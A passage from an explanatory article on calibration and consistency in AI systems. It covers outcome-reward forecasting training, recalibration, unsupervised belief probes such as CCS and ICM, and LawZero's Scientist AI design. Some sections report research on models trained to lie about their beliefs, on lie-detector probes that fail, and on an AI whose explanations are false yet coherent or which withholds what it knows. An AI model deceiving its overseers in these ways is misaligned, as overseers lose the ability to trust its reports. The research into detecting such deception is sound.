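which is highest when q = c. If a model reports 0.8 for a group of guesses and only 60% are right, lowering those reports to 0.6 raises its average score by 0.04. Unlike a consistency penalty, this score penalizes a coherent model whose probabilities are too high.

The score gives little reward for guessing on hard questions. Raising a guess's chance of being right from 0.05 to 0.10 raises the best expected score only from 0.0025 to 0.01. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model with this score alone, it answered "Unknown", with a probability near 0, in about 40% of samples. They then added one point for each correct answer, and "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. With the added point, the best expected score in the example rises from 0.0525 to 0.11, and q = c is still the best report. Rewarding only correct answers produced the worst probabilities,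 with an average score below 0, which a model can get by always reporting q = 0.

### Forecasting the news

Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the combined reward on about 52,000 questions that language models wrote from news articles, such as who would become a country's next prime minister. They also used 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus. The resulting model, OpenForecaster8B, was more accurate and better calibrated than the original on 302 questions about events from May to August 2025. Its calibration also improved on three benchmarks of factual knowledge and reasoning.

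No part of the reward measured consistency, yet the trained model did better on most of Paleka and colleagues' checks. These are the average profits that a trader could guarantee:

| Check | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| "P and Q" compared with P and Q | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 |
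| All ten checks | 0.031 | 0.026 |

The overall improvement in these detailed results is 15%, although the paper's main text gives 44%. Consistency on negation became 46% worse.

Training on outcomes can improve consistency because correct probabilities are coherent. If a model's answers to a question and its negation are each within 0.05 of the correct probability, they must sum to between 0.9 and 1.1. But the average score can improve without every answer improving. Nearly all the training questions asked for a short answer such as a name, so there were few opportunities to correct the model's answers about an event and its negation.

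A developer could reward both outcomes and consistency. Lee, Yang and colleagues argue in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) that outcome rewards for yes/no questions are too easy to get without good reasoning, and they suggest adding other rewards and subquestions. Andrews cites them as proposing rewards based on consistency. Their work is a position paper, so this is still a proposal, but Dragonevskiy's stable runs suggest that combining outcome and consistency rewards can work.

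OpenForecaster8B is a small model from 2025, so its results show what this training changed but not how well current models are calibrated. In October 2026, Kato used labels to estimate calibration error, which ranged from 0.059 for Jev to 0.217 for Qwen3.5-4B on news articles. Those labels record the topics of existing texts, so the estimates do not measure how well the models predict future events. Andrews and Sarkar tested predictions of later stock returns, but the Brier scores they used do not measure calibration separately.

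### How recalibration can break coherence

Developers can also use outcomes without retraining the model. They compare past reports with frequencies, then choose a function that converts each new report into a better calibrated one. Suppose a model is underconfident on yes/no questions, and the function

f(p) = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

corrects it. This function moves probabilities away from 0.5, so 0.8 becomes about 0.94 and 0.2 becomes about 0.06. It keeps the complement rule because f(p) + f(1 − p) = 1.

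When there are three labels and exactly one applies, f doesn't keep their probabilities consistent. If the model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, applying f to each gives about 0.50, 0.16 and 0.06, which sum to about 0.71 instead of 1. The sum falls whenever all three probabilities are positive. If the developer applied f to many such items, the average sum would be below 1, so the probabilities for at least one label would be miscalibrated.

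Choosing another function would not remove the problem. Suppose f(0) = 0 and f keeps every coherent set of three probabilities coherent. Applying f to a, 1 − a and 0 shows that f(a) + f(1 − a) = 1. Applying it to a, b and 1 − a − b then shows that f(a) + f(b) = f(a + b). The only function with values between 0 and 1 that satisfies both equations is f(p) = p, which leaves every probability unchanged.

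There are several ways to restore the sum, and they give different answers:

| Method | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply f separately | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Divide by the total | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Move to the closest coherent set | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Square the original answers, then divide by their total | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

Dividing by the total can make the answers less accurate. If label 3 is correct, dividing raises the total squared error from 1.16 to 1.38. Moving to the closest coherent set adds the same amount to each answer and lowers the error from 1.16 to 1.13. By the dominance theorem, this move would also lower the error if either of the other labels were correct. Both methods can still harm calibration. If label 1 is correct for half the items where its original answer is 0.50, the adjusted answers of 0.60 and 0.70 are both too high.

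The last method recalibrates all the labels together. The developer can use labelled data to choose the power, here 2, and the results always sum to 1. But a single power cannot correct a model that overestimates one label. The developer should calculate the probability of "label 1 or label 2" by adding the two new values, because asking the model about it separately could reintroduce an inconsistency. After any of these repairs, the developer needs labelled data to check whether calibration has improved.

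Dragonevskiy tested the closest-coherent repair on an untrained model's answers. The repair raised accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2% on negation pairs but lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs that presented the same claim in two formats. The theorem guarantees a lower total squared error for each pair, but the repair can still move an answer across 0.5 and make a correct judgment incorrect.

### Where outcome data run out

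Outcomes used for training come from the past, so a correction fitted to last year's forecasts may be wrong for this year's if conditions have changed. Chandak and colleagues found that accuracy and scores fell gradually between May and August 2025, as events moved further from the models' training data.

Old outcomes are also hard to use for training. Lee and colleagues note that a model may already know how a past event turned out and can answer by recalling the result. Questions can also contain their own answers. More than 40% of the news questions that Chandak and colleagues first selected did, and training without removing these leaks made the model's forecasts worse.

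Rare events provide very little feedback. An event with a 1 in 1,000 chance on each trial has a 37% chance of never happening in 1,000 independent trials, and an event twice as likely still has a 14% chance of never happening. A record with no events therefore can't reliably distinguish the two probabilities. The Brier score also penalizes errors in small probabilities very little. Reporting 0.01 when the correct probability is 0.001 raises the expected penalty by only 0.000081. The logarithmic score penalizes such errors more heavily, but the events are still too rare to provide much feedback.

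Other questions never resolve, and those that do may be unusual. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions with clear, short answers, and removed test questions that a model with a search tool could not answer. A model that is well calibrated on the remaining questions may still be poorly calibrated on vague or disputed ones.

Even many recorded outcomes for one kind of claim may not settle a related question. In the earlier example, a news source was careful with probability 0.6, and its claim was true with probability 0.9 if it was careful and 0.4 if it was careless, so the claim's overall probability was 0.70. We get the same 0.70 if the source is careful with probability 0.2 and its claim is true with probability 0.9 if it is careful and 0.65 if it is careless. Both sets of probabilities are coherent. If nobody ever finds out which sources were careful, a record showing that 70% of such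 claims are true fits both sets equally well.

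## Consistency as a way to find beliefs inside a model

A developer can look for beliefs inside a model even when nobody will ever record the correct answers. A language model turns each text it processes into activations, long lists of numbers from which it computes the next word. If the model has computed whether a statement is true, its activations may contain that information even when its output is false, perhaps because it is reproducing a common misconception. Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed finding this information without labelled answers in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They reasoned that truth obeys logical rules that few other features in a model are likely to obey, so a search for a feature that obeys them might find truth.

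Fitting a probe only to satisfy consistency constraints tests whether those constraints can determine what a number means. If they can, the probe should track truth, and a probe that tracks something else should not satisfy the constraints equally well.

### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method from Burns and colleagues, turns yes/no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" into contrast pairs. Each pair is two texts that are identical except that one ends with "Yes" and the other with "No". The researchers run the model on both texts and record its activations at the last token.

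The two sets of activations differ most obviously because their texts end in different words, "Yes" or "No". CCS removes this difference by subtracting the average activation of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, and doing the same for the "No" texts. The main remaining difference within a pair should then be that one text is true and the other false.

The probe takes a weighted sum of the normalised activations and converts it into a number between 0 and 1. Let p₊ be its output for the "Yes" text and p₋ its output for the "No" text. CCS looks for the weights that minimise the average over all pairs of

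loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + [min(p₊, p₋)]².

The first term penalises violations of the complement rule. The second rewards confidence, because otherwise the probe could give 0.5 to everything.

Suppose the probe gives 0.8 to "Yes" and 0.3 to "No" for the question about cats. The two estimates of "yes" are then 0.8 and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the loss is (0.8 − 0.7)² + 0.3² = 0.10. CCS averages the two estimates to get 0.75, so the answer is "yes".

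| p₊ | p₋ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The confidence term is a reason to doubt that the outputs are calibrated. Even when the evidence supports a probability of 0.7, the coherent pair (0.7, 0.3) has a higher loss than (1, 0). The incoherent pair (0.4, 0.4) also has a lower loss than the coherent pair (0.5, 0.5). Burns and colleagues list calibrating the probe's probabilities as a possible improvement to their method.

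They tested CCS on ten sets of questions. Averaged over five models, all from 2022 or earlier, its accuracy was 71.2%. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. Beginning the prompt with wrongly answered questions lowered the direct accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS's accuracy on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

These results are good evidence that activations can contain information about truth that a model's answers lack, but weaker evidence that consistency is the reason it was found. A simpler method had an average accuracy of 70.1% without using the loss. It takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the direction in which these differences vary most, called the first principal component.

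### Why any yes/no feature can satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss cannot single out truth. For any yes/no feature of a question, such as having an even number of letters, let h be 1 if the question has it and 0 otherwise. A probe with p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h has a consistency term of [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. Its confidence term is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, although its answers depend only on that feature.

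A second theorem shows that a probe whose outputs lie between 0 and 1 can be changed to give any set of answers without changing its loss. Wherever the probe disagrees with the chosen answers, the change replaces both of its outputs with one minus their value. For example, the pair (0.8, 0.3) becomes (0.2, 0.7), which changes the answer from "yes" to "no". The outputs now sum to 0.9 instead of 1.1, which is just as far from 1. Farquhar and colleagues use a corrected confidence term that measures how close the nearest output is to either 0 or 1, and this distance is 0.2 for both pairs. The loss therefore stays the same, as it did for the system that swapped "rain" and "wind".

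The theorems show which probes the loss permits, but they don't predict which one training will find. A linear probe may be unable to compute the number of letters from the activations, and even if it can, training may find a different probe. The feature the probe tracks depends on the model, the prompt and the training method, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

### An inserted word and a character's opinion

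The first experiment used film reviews and the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. In each pair of texts, one called the review "positive" and the other called it "negative". The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of both texts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half.

A probe that tracked only the inserted word would violate the complement rule, because the word is the same in both texts. But a probe can satisfy the loss by giving probability 1 to "positive" with "Banana" and to "negative" with "Shed", and 0 to the other two combinations. The researchers trained 50 probes that differed only in their random starting weights. Many identified the inserted word with 100% accuracy. Accuracy at identifying positive reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing.

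The second experiment replaced the inserted word with an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and included her opinion, chosen at random, that the review was positive or negative. The probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough to produce this effect in Chinchilla, but it took several mentions to produce a similar effect in T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have detected whether the final word matched the word in her opinion, so we can't conclude that they had found a representation of Alice's beliefs.

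In the third experiment, the prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who gives the wrong topic whenever a text is about a company, and showed her doing so, but never stated her opinion of the text being classified. Almost half of Chinchilla's CCS probes gave Alice's answer on texts about companies, while the probes did well on other topics, where Alice answers correctly. The principal-component method usually gave the correct topic even for companies, so the method with the consistency loss was more easily misled here.

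Stricter consistency constraints might exclude inserted words, but they would be less useful for excluding the beliefs of characters. An idealised expert's assertions satisfy all the probability axioms, and a consistent conspiracy theorist's beliefs could too. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent many such sets of beliefs, because knowing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps predict what they write.

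Probes fitted in other ways also have trouble when a model plays a character. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three language models play characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, and tested eight existing lie-detection probes on the 8,916 responses. Many of the probes failed, especially at telling correct answers from incorrect ones given under the same character prompt. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to say the opposite of what they believed, and checked those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Detectors that used activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

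### Four standards for calling something a belief

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) used the open model LLaMA 30B to test CCS and a method that trains a probe on labels. They report that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. According to Farquhar and colleagues' summary, CCS sometimes learned features uncorrelated with truth.

Levinstein and Herrmann reject several arguments that language models have no beliefs, and they don't draw that conclusion themselves. Their conceptual objection to CCS is that even if a model has beliefs, consistency alone cannot guarantee that a probe has found them.

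The same two philosophers later proposed four standards for a belief representation in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024):

- **Accuracy:** it usually matches the truth on questions whose answers we know.
- **Coherence:** its values for related statements fit together.
- **Uniformity:** the model represents truth in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it when producing its answers.

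They expect many structures in a model to be approximately coherent, even across a wide range of sentences, so coherence isn't enough to identify beliefs. Accuracy on known questions isn't enough either, because a probe that is accurate on those may fail on new ones. If a representation is highly uniform across subjects, we have more reason to trust it where we can't check the answers. Uniformity and coherence both come in degrees, and real models probably fall between the extremes.

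By these standards, the "Banana" probe is coherent but not accurate. A probe that tracks Alice's beliefs can be both coherent and accurate on any subject where Alice is right, so we need one of the other standards to tell her beliefs from the model's. For example, we could change the activations in the direction the probe reads and see whether the model's answers change only when it is speaking for Alice. The original CCS probes show some uniformity, since probes trained on one kind of task often worked on another.

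These standards apply only to beliefs stored as internal representations. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many accounts of belief don't require such representations. On Lewis's account, for instance, an agent's credences depend only on how it is disposed to act.

### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a second criterion to consistency. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), has the model label a set of examples as true or false, then trains the model on those labels. It looks for the set of labels with the highest score:

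score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label given all the others) − (number of contradictions).

The number α sets the weight of the first part, which Wen and colleagues call mutual predictability. Mutual predictability is high when the model can predict each label from the others. Suppose the examples include "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests". If the model is given the first with the label "true", it will predict that the second is true as well, because both fit its concept of harmlessness.

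The labels would also be easy to predict if every statement were labelled true. The second part of the score penalises this, because the data include both "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "lying is more harmless than honesty", which can't both be true. For maths problems, the rule is that two different answers to the same problem can't both be right.

ICM can't try every possible set of labels, so it starts with about eight random labels and adds or changes one at a time. It repairs any contradictions and keeps the change if the score improves. Early in the search, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, which helps it escape a bad start.

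The table shows accuracy after training on ICM's labels and on existing labels, alongside the best CCS probe for each task.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Existing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Checking maths solutions (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Choosing the better reply (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The existing labels for the first two tasks are the benchmarks' correct answers. For Alpaca, they are judgments by individual people, while the test uses the majority view of four people. ICM was also about 80% accurate at guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote, compared with 60% for human annotators. Wen and colleagues then used a variant of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant scored as well as one trained with human labels, though it did worse on maths and code.

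The "coherence" in ICM's name means more than agreement with the probability axioms, and the explicit logical checks are a smaller part of it. When the researchers removed those checks, results on TruthfulQA became only moderately worse, but on Alpaca the search almost always collapsed to giving every example the same label. Wen and colleagues consider mutual predictability the most important part of the method and suggest that it may also enforce subtler kinds of consistency. ICM outputs true/false labels, so these results don't show whether a model's probabilities are calibrated.

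Because it relies on mutual predictability, ICM can find only concepts that are already salient to the model, meaning prominent in how the model represents the examples. Wen and colleagues made up a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. They add that people would still need to check whether the model interprets a concept as intended.

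### When truth is not the most prominent feature

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when another feature is more salient than truth. It compares several methods on Llama 3.1 models, including CCS, the principal-component method and probes trained on labels from an easier task. It replaces ICM with bootstrapping, which needs less compute and had produced labels about as accurate as ICM's in earlier work. In bootstrapping, the model labels the examples in several rounds, and each round's labels become worked examples for the next.

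In one test, each model had to choose the better of two solutions to a maths problem, after the prompt mentioned a professor's answer that matched one of them at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Less salient changes had less effect, with most methods' accuracy changing by less than 5 points when exclamation marks and other punctuation were added to one solution, and by less than 2 when its tense was changed.

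Another test used political statements that fact-checkers had rated. When the question was whether a statement was left-wing, every method classified the statements by political leaning. When the question was whether a statement was factually correct, every type of method except a weighted combination of many principal-component probes still matched political leaning better than factual correctness. A developer with no labels to check against could not detect this mistake from the output.

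The researchers also mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no objectively correct answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give the opinions intermediate scores and give confident scores only to the maths. All the methods gave the opinions scores about as confident as those for the maths. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that this mixture is unrealistic, and that some methods, including CCS, partly separated the examples by data set. Still, the test shows that a method can give a confident score to a claim that is neither true nor false, so there is no frequency of truth for the score to match.

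### What narrowed the search

Defenders of these methods can accept that consistency doesn't identify truth by itself. In a companion post, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, Collin Burns argues that methods that don't rely on human labels are more likely to keep working as models surpass the people who would label their answers. He suggests that only a few features in a model will be as consistent as truth, so researchers could list them and work out which one represents what the model knows. Farquhar and colleagues disagree that there will be only a few.

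Consistency narrows the search. Suppose a probe outputs either 0 or 1 for each statement in ten contrast pairs. Of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible output patterns, only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 have zero loss, so consistency rules out more than 99.9% of them. But the remaining 1,024 include every possible way of answering the ten questions, right or wrong.

The CCS loss excludes any pattern that gives both texts of some pair the same output, which rules out features the two texts share, such as the length of a review. Subtracting one text's activations from the other's also cancels whatever they share. This helps explain why the principal-component method does nearly as well as CCS even though it doesn't use the loss. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict.

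Normalisation also rules out a probe that always answers "yes", which would otherwise have zero loss because it gives 1 to every "Yes" text and 0 to every "No" text. It does this by subtracting the averages, which works best when about half the correct answers are "yes". If they all were, every "Yes" text would be true, and subtracting the average could also remove the information about truth. Canavan and colleagues found that CCS did worse when its training set contained only correct maths solutions. Surprisingly, a training set of only incorrect solutions did not have this effect.

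In the original tests, Burns and colleagues also used labels to balance their data sets and to decide which end of the probe's scale meant "true", since the loss doesn't determine this. They suggest that conjunctions could settle the direction without labels, which makes sense because "A and B" is true only when both parts are.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove distracting features before fitting the probe, by sorting the contrast pairs into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. If the "Banana" and "Shed" texts form separate clusters, this removes the difference that misled CCS. But in their test with the professor's opinion, Canavan and colleagues found that it was not appreciably better than ordinary normalisation. They also tried adding labels from an easier task to the CCS loss, and combining many different probes. Both methods helped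 sometimes, but not reliably.

Pretraining explains much of the rest, because it determines which concepts are salient in a model. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) analyzes methods such as ICM and bootstrapping theoretically, treating the pretrained model as a prior. It proves that self-improvement succeeds when this prior approximates the data-generating process well. Similarly, in the results about Bayesian forecasters, coherence led to calibration only if the prior had not ruled out what actually happened. The paper also describes the full training pipeline as semi-supervised, even though the search for coherent labels uses no outside labels.

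## Scientist AI: a design that relies on consistency and more

Methods such as CCS look for beliefs inside a model trained to predict text. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to train a model that estimates what is true instead of imitating what people write. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe this design, called Scientist AI, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* and argue that it would be accurate and safe. Their argument uses consistency throughout, but each conclusion also needs other premises.

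### Facts and claims

The core of the design is a neural network called the Predictor, written Q. Given a context x and a statement y, it returns a probability, Q(y | x). Each valid statement names a statement-variable, which equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" is a valid statement, but "Hello!" is not, because it can't be true or false.

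Before training, a program turns ordinary text into statements that are true. It marks direct measurements, the outputs of computations that were run, and proven statements as facts. Nearly everything else, including most claims in scientific papers, becomes a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the example of an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would learn to repeat the claim, whereas the Predictor would mainly learn about the people who make it.

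With so few statements marked as facts, the Predictor could learn to predict only what people say. The design therefore adds latent statements. Whenever a record states that someone claimed x, training must treat "x is true" as a possible part of the explanation. Suppose a blog reports that a bridge is closed. Before the report, the probability that the bridge was closed was 0.5. The blog would report a closure with probability 0.9 if the bridge were closed and 0.3 if it were open. After the report, the probability that the bridge is closed is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. A user could ask for this probability separately from the probability that the blog reported a closure, which is 1.

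### Two routes to an answer

The Predictor can answer directly, or it can average over explanations. A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that bear on the question, and the Predictor assigns them probabilities. For example, if the question is whether a mathematical conjecture is true, the Explainer might propose a lemma. The Predictor gives the lemma a probability of 0.8, and gives the conjecture 0.9 if the lemma is true and 0.3 if it is false. The system repeatedly samples whether the lemma is true and averages the resulting probabilities for the conjecture, which gives about 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. It can also show the user the lemma as part of its explanation.

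If the Predictor were coherent, its direct answer would already be 0.78, and averaging over any other lemma would also give 0.78. Averaging can improve an answer only because the Predictor is incoherent. Bengio and colleagues accept that the Predictor will never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution, and they expect averaging to make its answers more coherent and accurate. That remains to be tested, since Potash found that current models' rebuilt answers were closer to the truth than their direct ones less than half the time.

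Incoherence also gives the Explainer some influence over the answer. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the Explainer doesn't need to be trustworthy as long as a neutral estimator evaluates its arguments. But if one lemma leads to a probability of 0.78 and another to 0.60, the answer depends on which lemma the Explainer proposes. Averaging over several lemmas reduces this influence but doesn't remove it.

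### What the training objective penalises

The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, Pₙ. It comes from a prior, P₀, over causal models, which are programs that specify how each variable depends on others. Conditioning P₀ on the n training records gives Pₙ. Bengio and colleagues require a training loss, J, such that

J(Pₙ) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every other Predictor Q.

J therefore penalises every departure from the posterior, including coherent ones. For example, a Predictor that assigns a probability of 0.95 to the bridge being closed and 0.05 to it being open satisfies the complement rule, but J penalises it because the posterior probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25.

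The researchers require the posterior to be the minimum of J, but they don't construct an explicit loss with this property. They add that J should be an average of losses on separate questions, should give enough weight to questions about harm, and must never reward a Predictor for the consequences of releasing its answers. One way to avoid such rewards is to train some answers to explain past records, then derive predictions about the future from those answers without letting errors in the predictions change the explanations.

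The researchers describe this kind of training as removing inconsistencies, an idea that comes from Oliver Richardson (2022), in *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph*. A probabilistic dependency graph is a collection of probability distributions that need not agree with each other, each with a weight, β, for how much confidence we have in it. For distributions p₁, p₂, … and a single candidate measure μ, the mismatch is

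β₁ D(μ ‖ p₁) + β₂ D(μ ‖ p₂) + …,

where D is relative entropy, a measure of difference that is 0 only when the two distributions are equal. (For conditional probabilities, D is averaged over the conditions.) The inconsistency of the collection is the smallest mismatch that any μ can achieve.

The bridge example has a prior and an observation that we treat as certain. Under the prior, the probability that the blog reports a closure is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. Richardson proves that the inconsistency between a prior and an observation treated as certain is minus the natural logarithm of the observation's prior probability, here −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51. The best-fitting μ is the posterior, which gives the closure a probability of 0.75.

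We can now add the Predictor's answer to the collection with a weight of 1. If the answer is 0.75, the inconsistency stays at 0.51 because the answer matches the posterior. If the answer is 0.95, the best compromise gives the closure a probability of about 0.88, and the inconsistency rises to 0.60. In this small example, the inconsistency minus 0.51 is the kind of loss that Bengio and colleagues require.

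The prior and the observation determine where this minimum is. If the prior probability of a closure were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the minimum would move from 0.75 to 0.25. If we removed the prior and the observation, any answer between 0 and 1 would have an inconsistency of 0. "Inconsistency" here covers much more than violations of the probability axioms. For example, Richardson shows that the usual loss for training classifiers on labels equals, up to a constant, the inconsistency between the classifier and data that we treat as certain.

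There can also be several ways to remove an inconsistency. *Local Inconsistency Resolution* (Samiei, Shakerinava and colleagues, 2026) considers a classifier whose prediction differs from an image's label. We can change the network, as in ordinary training, change the label to match the prediction, or alter the image until the network gives it the desired label, as attackers do to fool classifiers. Scientist AI avoids this ambiguity by keeping the prior and the data fixed and changing only the Predictor.

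Calculating inconsistency exactly is impractical for large problems. *Local Inconsistency Resolution* describes the calculation as NP-hard in general, which means no known method is fast in every case. *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2023) proves that even approximating inconsistency closely enough is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula. Samiei and colleagues therefore work on a small part of the graph at a time, although fixing one inconsistency can create others elsewhere. They tested this method on artificial graphs and used it to improve the training of GFlowNets, a type of generative model, but they did not train a Scientist AI.

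### What calibration depends on

The case for accuracy has three parts, which rest on different premises.

| Conclusion | Premises | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The Predictor's answers approach the posterior | The loss has the posterior as its only minimum, and training converges with enough computation | Required and assumed |
| The posterior approaches the truth about observable matters | Some causal model under consideration is correct, and the data are informative | Required |
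| "x is true" means what we think it means | Factual latent statements dominate the explanations, and meanings generalise to new statements | Assumed, with informal arguments |

Bengio and colleagues assume that, as training continues, the Predictor's answers get close to the posterior for nearly all the questions that users ask. They then prove that the Predictor will rarely give a confident answer when the posterior doesn't support one, such as an answer above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.9. The proof is valid but adds little to the assumption. Any such answer differs from the posterior by more than 0.05, and the assumption already implies that errors of that size become rare. Since "rare" refers to the questions that users typically ask, the Predictor could still be confidently wrong about an unusual one, as the researchers acknowledge.

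The posterior can also be wrong. The researchers call the Predictor "honest" if its answers approximate the posterior and are not chosen for their effects, so an honest answer can still be mistaken. The posterior can approach the truth only if at least one causal model under consideration is correct and has a positive prior probability. This resembles the earlier condition that a Bayesian forecaster must not rule out what actually happens. It is easier to accept here because the models can be programs of any length, so they can express every known scientific theory, although finding the correct one with limited computation is a separate problem.

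The data must also eventually reveal everything about the correct model that observable variables could reveal. Even then, some questions stay open. For example, no record of true and false claims could tell apart the two earlier models of news sources, one giving a source a 0.6 probability of being careful and the other 0.2. With equal prior weights, the posterior probability that a source is careful stays at 0.4. If the first model starts with a weight of 0.9, the posterior stays at 0.56. A Predictor can match either posterior perfectly without matching the actual frequency of careful sources.

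For such cases, the researchers propose asking about the posterior itself. "The posterior probability is between 0.35 and 0.45" is a mathematical claim that is either true or false once we fix the prior and the data, so a Predictor could in principle learn to judge it. Even if it judges correctly, the posterior still depends on the prior.

Publishing a forecast can also change the event, which would otherwise defeat the accuracy-dominance argument. Scientist AI therefore treats publication as an action. The system should release a number q only if the Predictor would still give q after accounting for the effect of releasing it. Suppose a bank run has a probability of 0.2 if the published forecast is below 0.5, and 0.9 otherwise. Forecasts of 0.2 and 0.9 both pass this test, so consistency doesn't determine which to publish. The design leaves the choice to separate code with explicit criteria,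 such as preferring the less harmful forecast.

### What meaning depends on

The mathematical framework defines a statement-variable as 1 when its statement is true, but a trained network may not use the statement in the same way. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that wording alone does not fix the meaning of a latent statement, so they make two assumptions. They assume that the best explanations of the data will usually include facts about the world as well as facts about what people said. They also assume that, with enough data and computation, the Predictor will not confidently reject the intended reading of a question unless the data justify it.

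Their main argument for these assumptions is that facts are efficient explanations. If a compound has some property, that single fact can explain measurements, papers in several languages and remarks by many people. An unusual reading of the words would need a longer description to fit the same records. If the prior halves a model's probability for each extra bit of description, a reading that takes 20 more bits starts out about a million times less probable than the ordinary one. This is a good argument against bizarre readings.

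The argument is weaker against a simple rival interpretation, that "x is true" means an idealised expert would assert x. As shown earlier, the probabilities of such assertions satisfy every axiom. Scientist AI records what real experts say separately, and measurements count against the rival where experts are wrong. But where nobody has measured anything, both interpretations may fit the records equally well. The argument then depends on the Predictor applying the intended meaning from subjects where facts are available to subjects where they aren't. Canavan and colleagues found that unsupervised methods can track political leaning instead of factual correctness, which is a reason for caution, although they studied language models trained on ordinary text.

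The researchers call these assumptions empirical premises and suggest ways to test them. Developers could compare answers about x with answers about someone claiming x, and check whether answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation. They could also test the Predictor on subjects with few marked facts in the training data. Paraphrase and translation checks are consistency checks, so a Predictor that misread a word the same way everywhere could pass them. Questions with known answers would be more informative, especially those that experts get wrong.

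Differences in meaning can also look like ordinary inconsistencies. *Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2020), which introduced these graphs, gives an example in which two sets of probabilities may conflict because they use different definitions of "gun". In that case, looking up the law is better than calculating a compromise between the probabilities.

In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, an audience member asked which part of the project might prove hardest, and Bengio (2025) named drift in the meanings of the latent statements. He said he had arguments against it but could not completely rule it out. He suggested checking whether the statements' meanings match an ordinary language model's interpretation of them. This would add evidence from outside the Predictor, but both models could get a meaning wrong in the same way.

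### A false explanation that passes every check

"ELK" in the talk's title stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. Bengio and colleagues say their design only partly solves this problem. The Explainer must express its reasoning in statements that people can read and the Predictor can evaluate, but the network might also contain knowledge that never appears in such statements. Bengio argues that the system's confident answers would be trustworthy with enough data and computation, although it might still withhold what it knows.

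The researchers also claim that if an explanation looks plausible but doesn't support its conclusion, the probabilities must violate consistency constraints, and J will penalise them. Suppose the Predictor has to judge whether a software patch will cause a security breach, and the Explainer proposes that the patch changes only the wording of error messages.

| Set of answers | Only wording changes | Breach if so | Breach if not | Breach, implied | Breach, reported |
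|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported conclusion | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| False but coherent account | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Posterior | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

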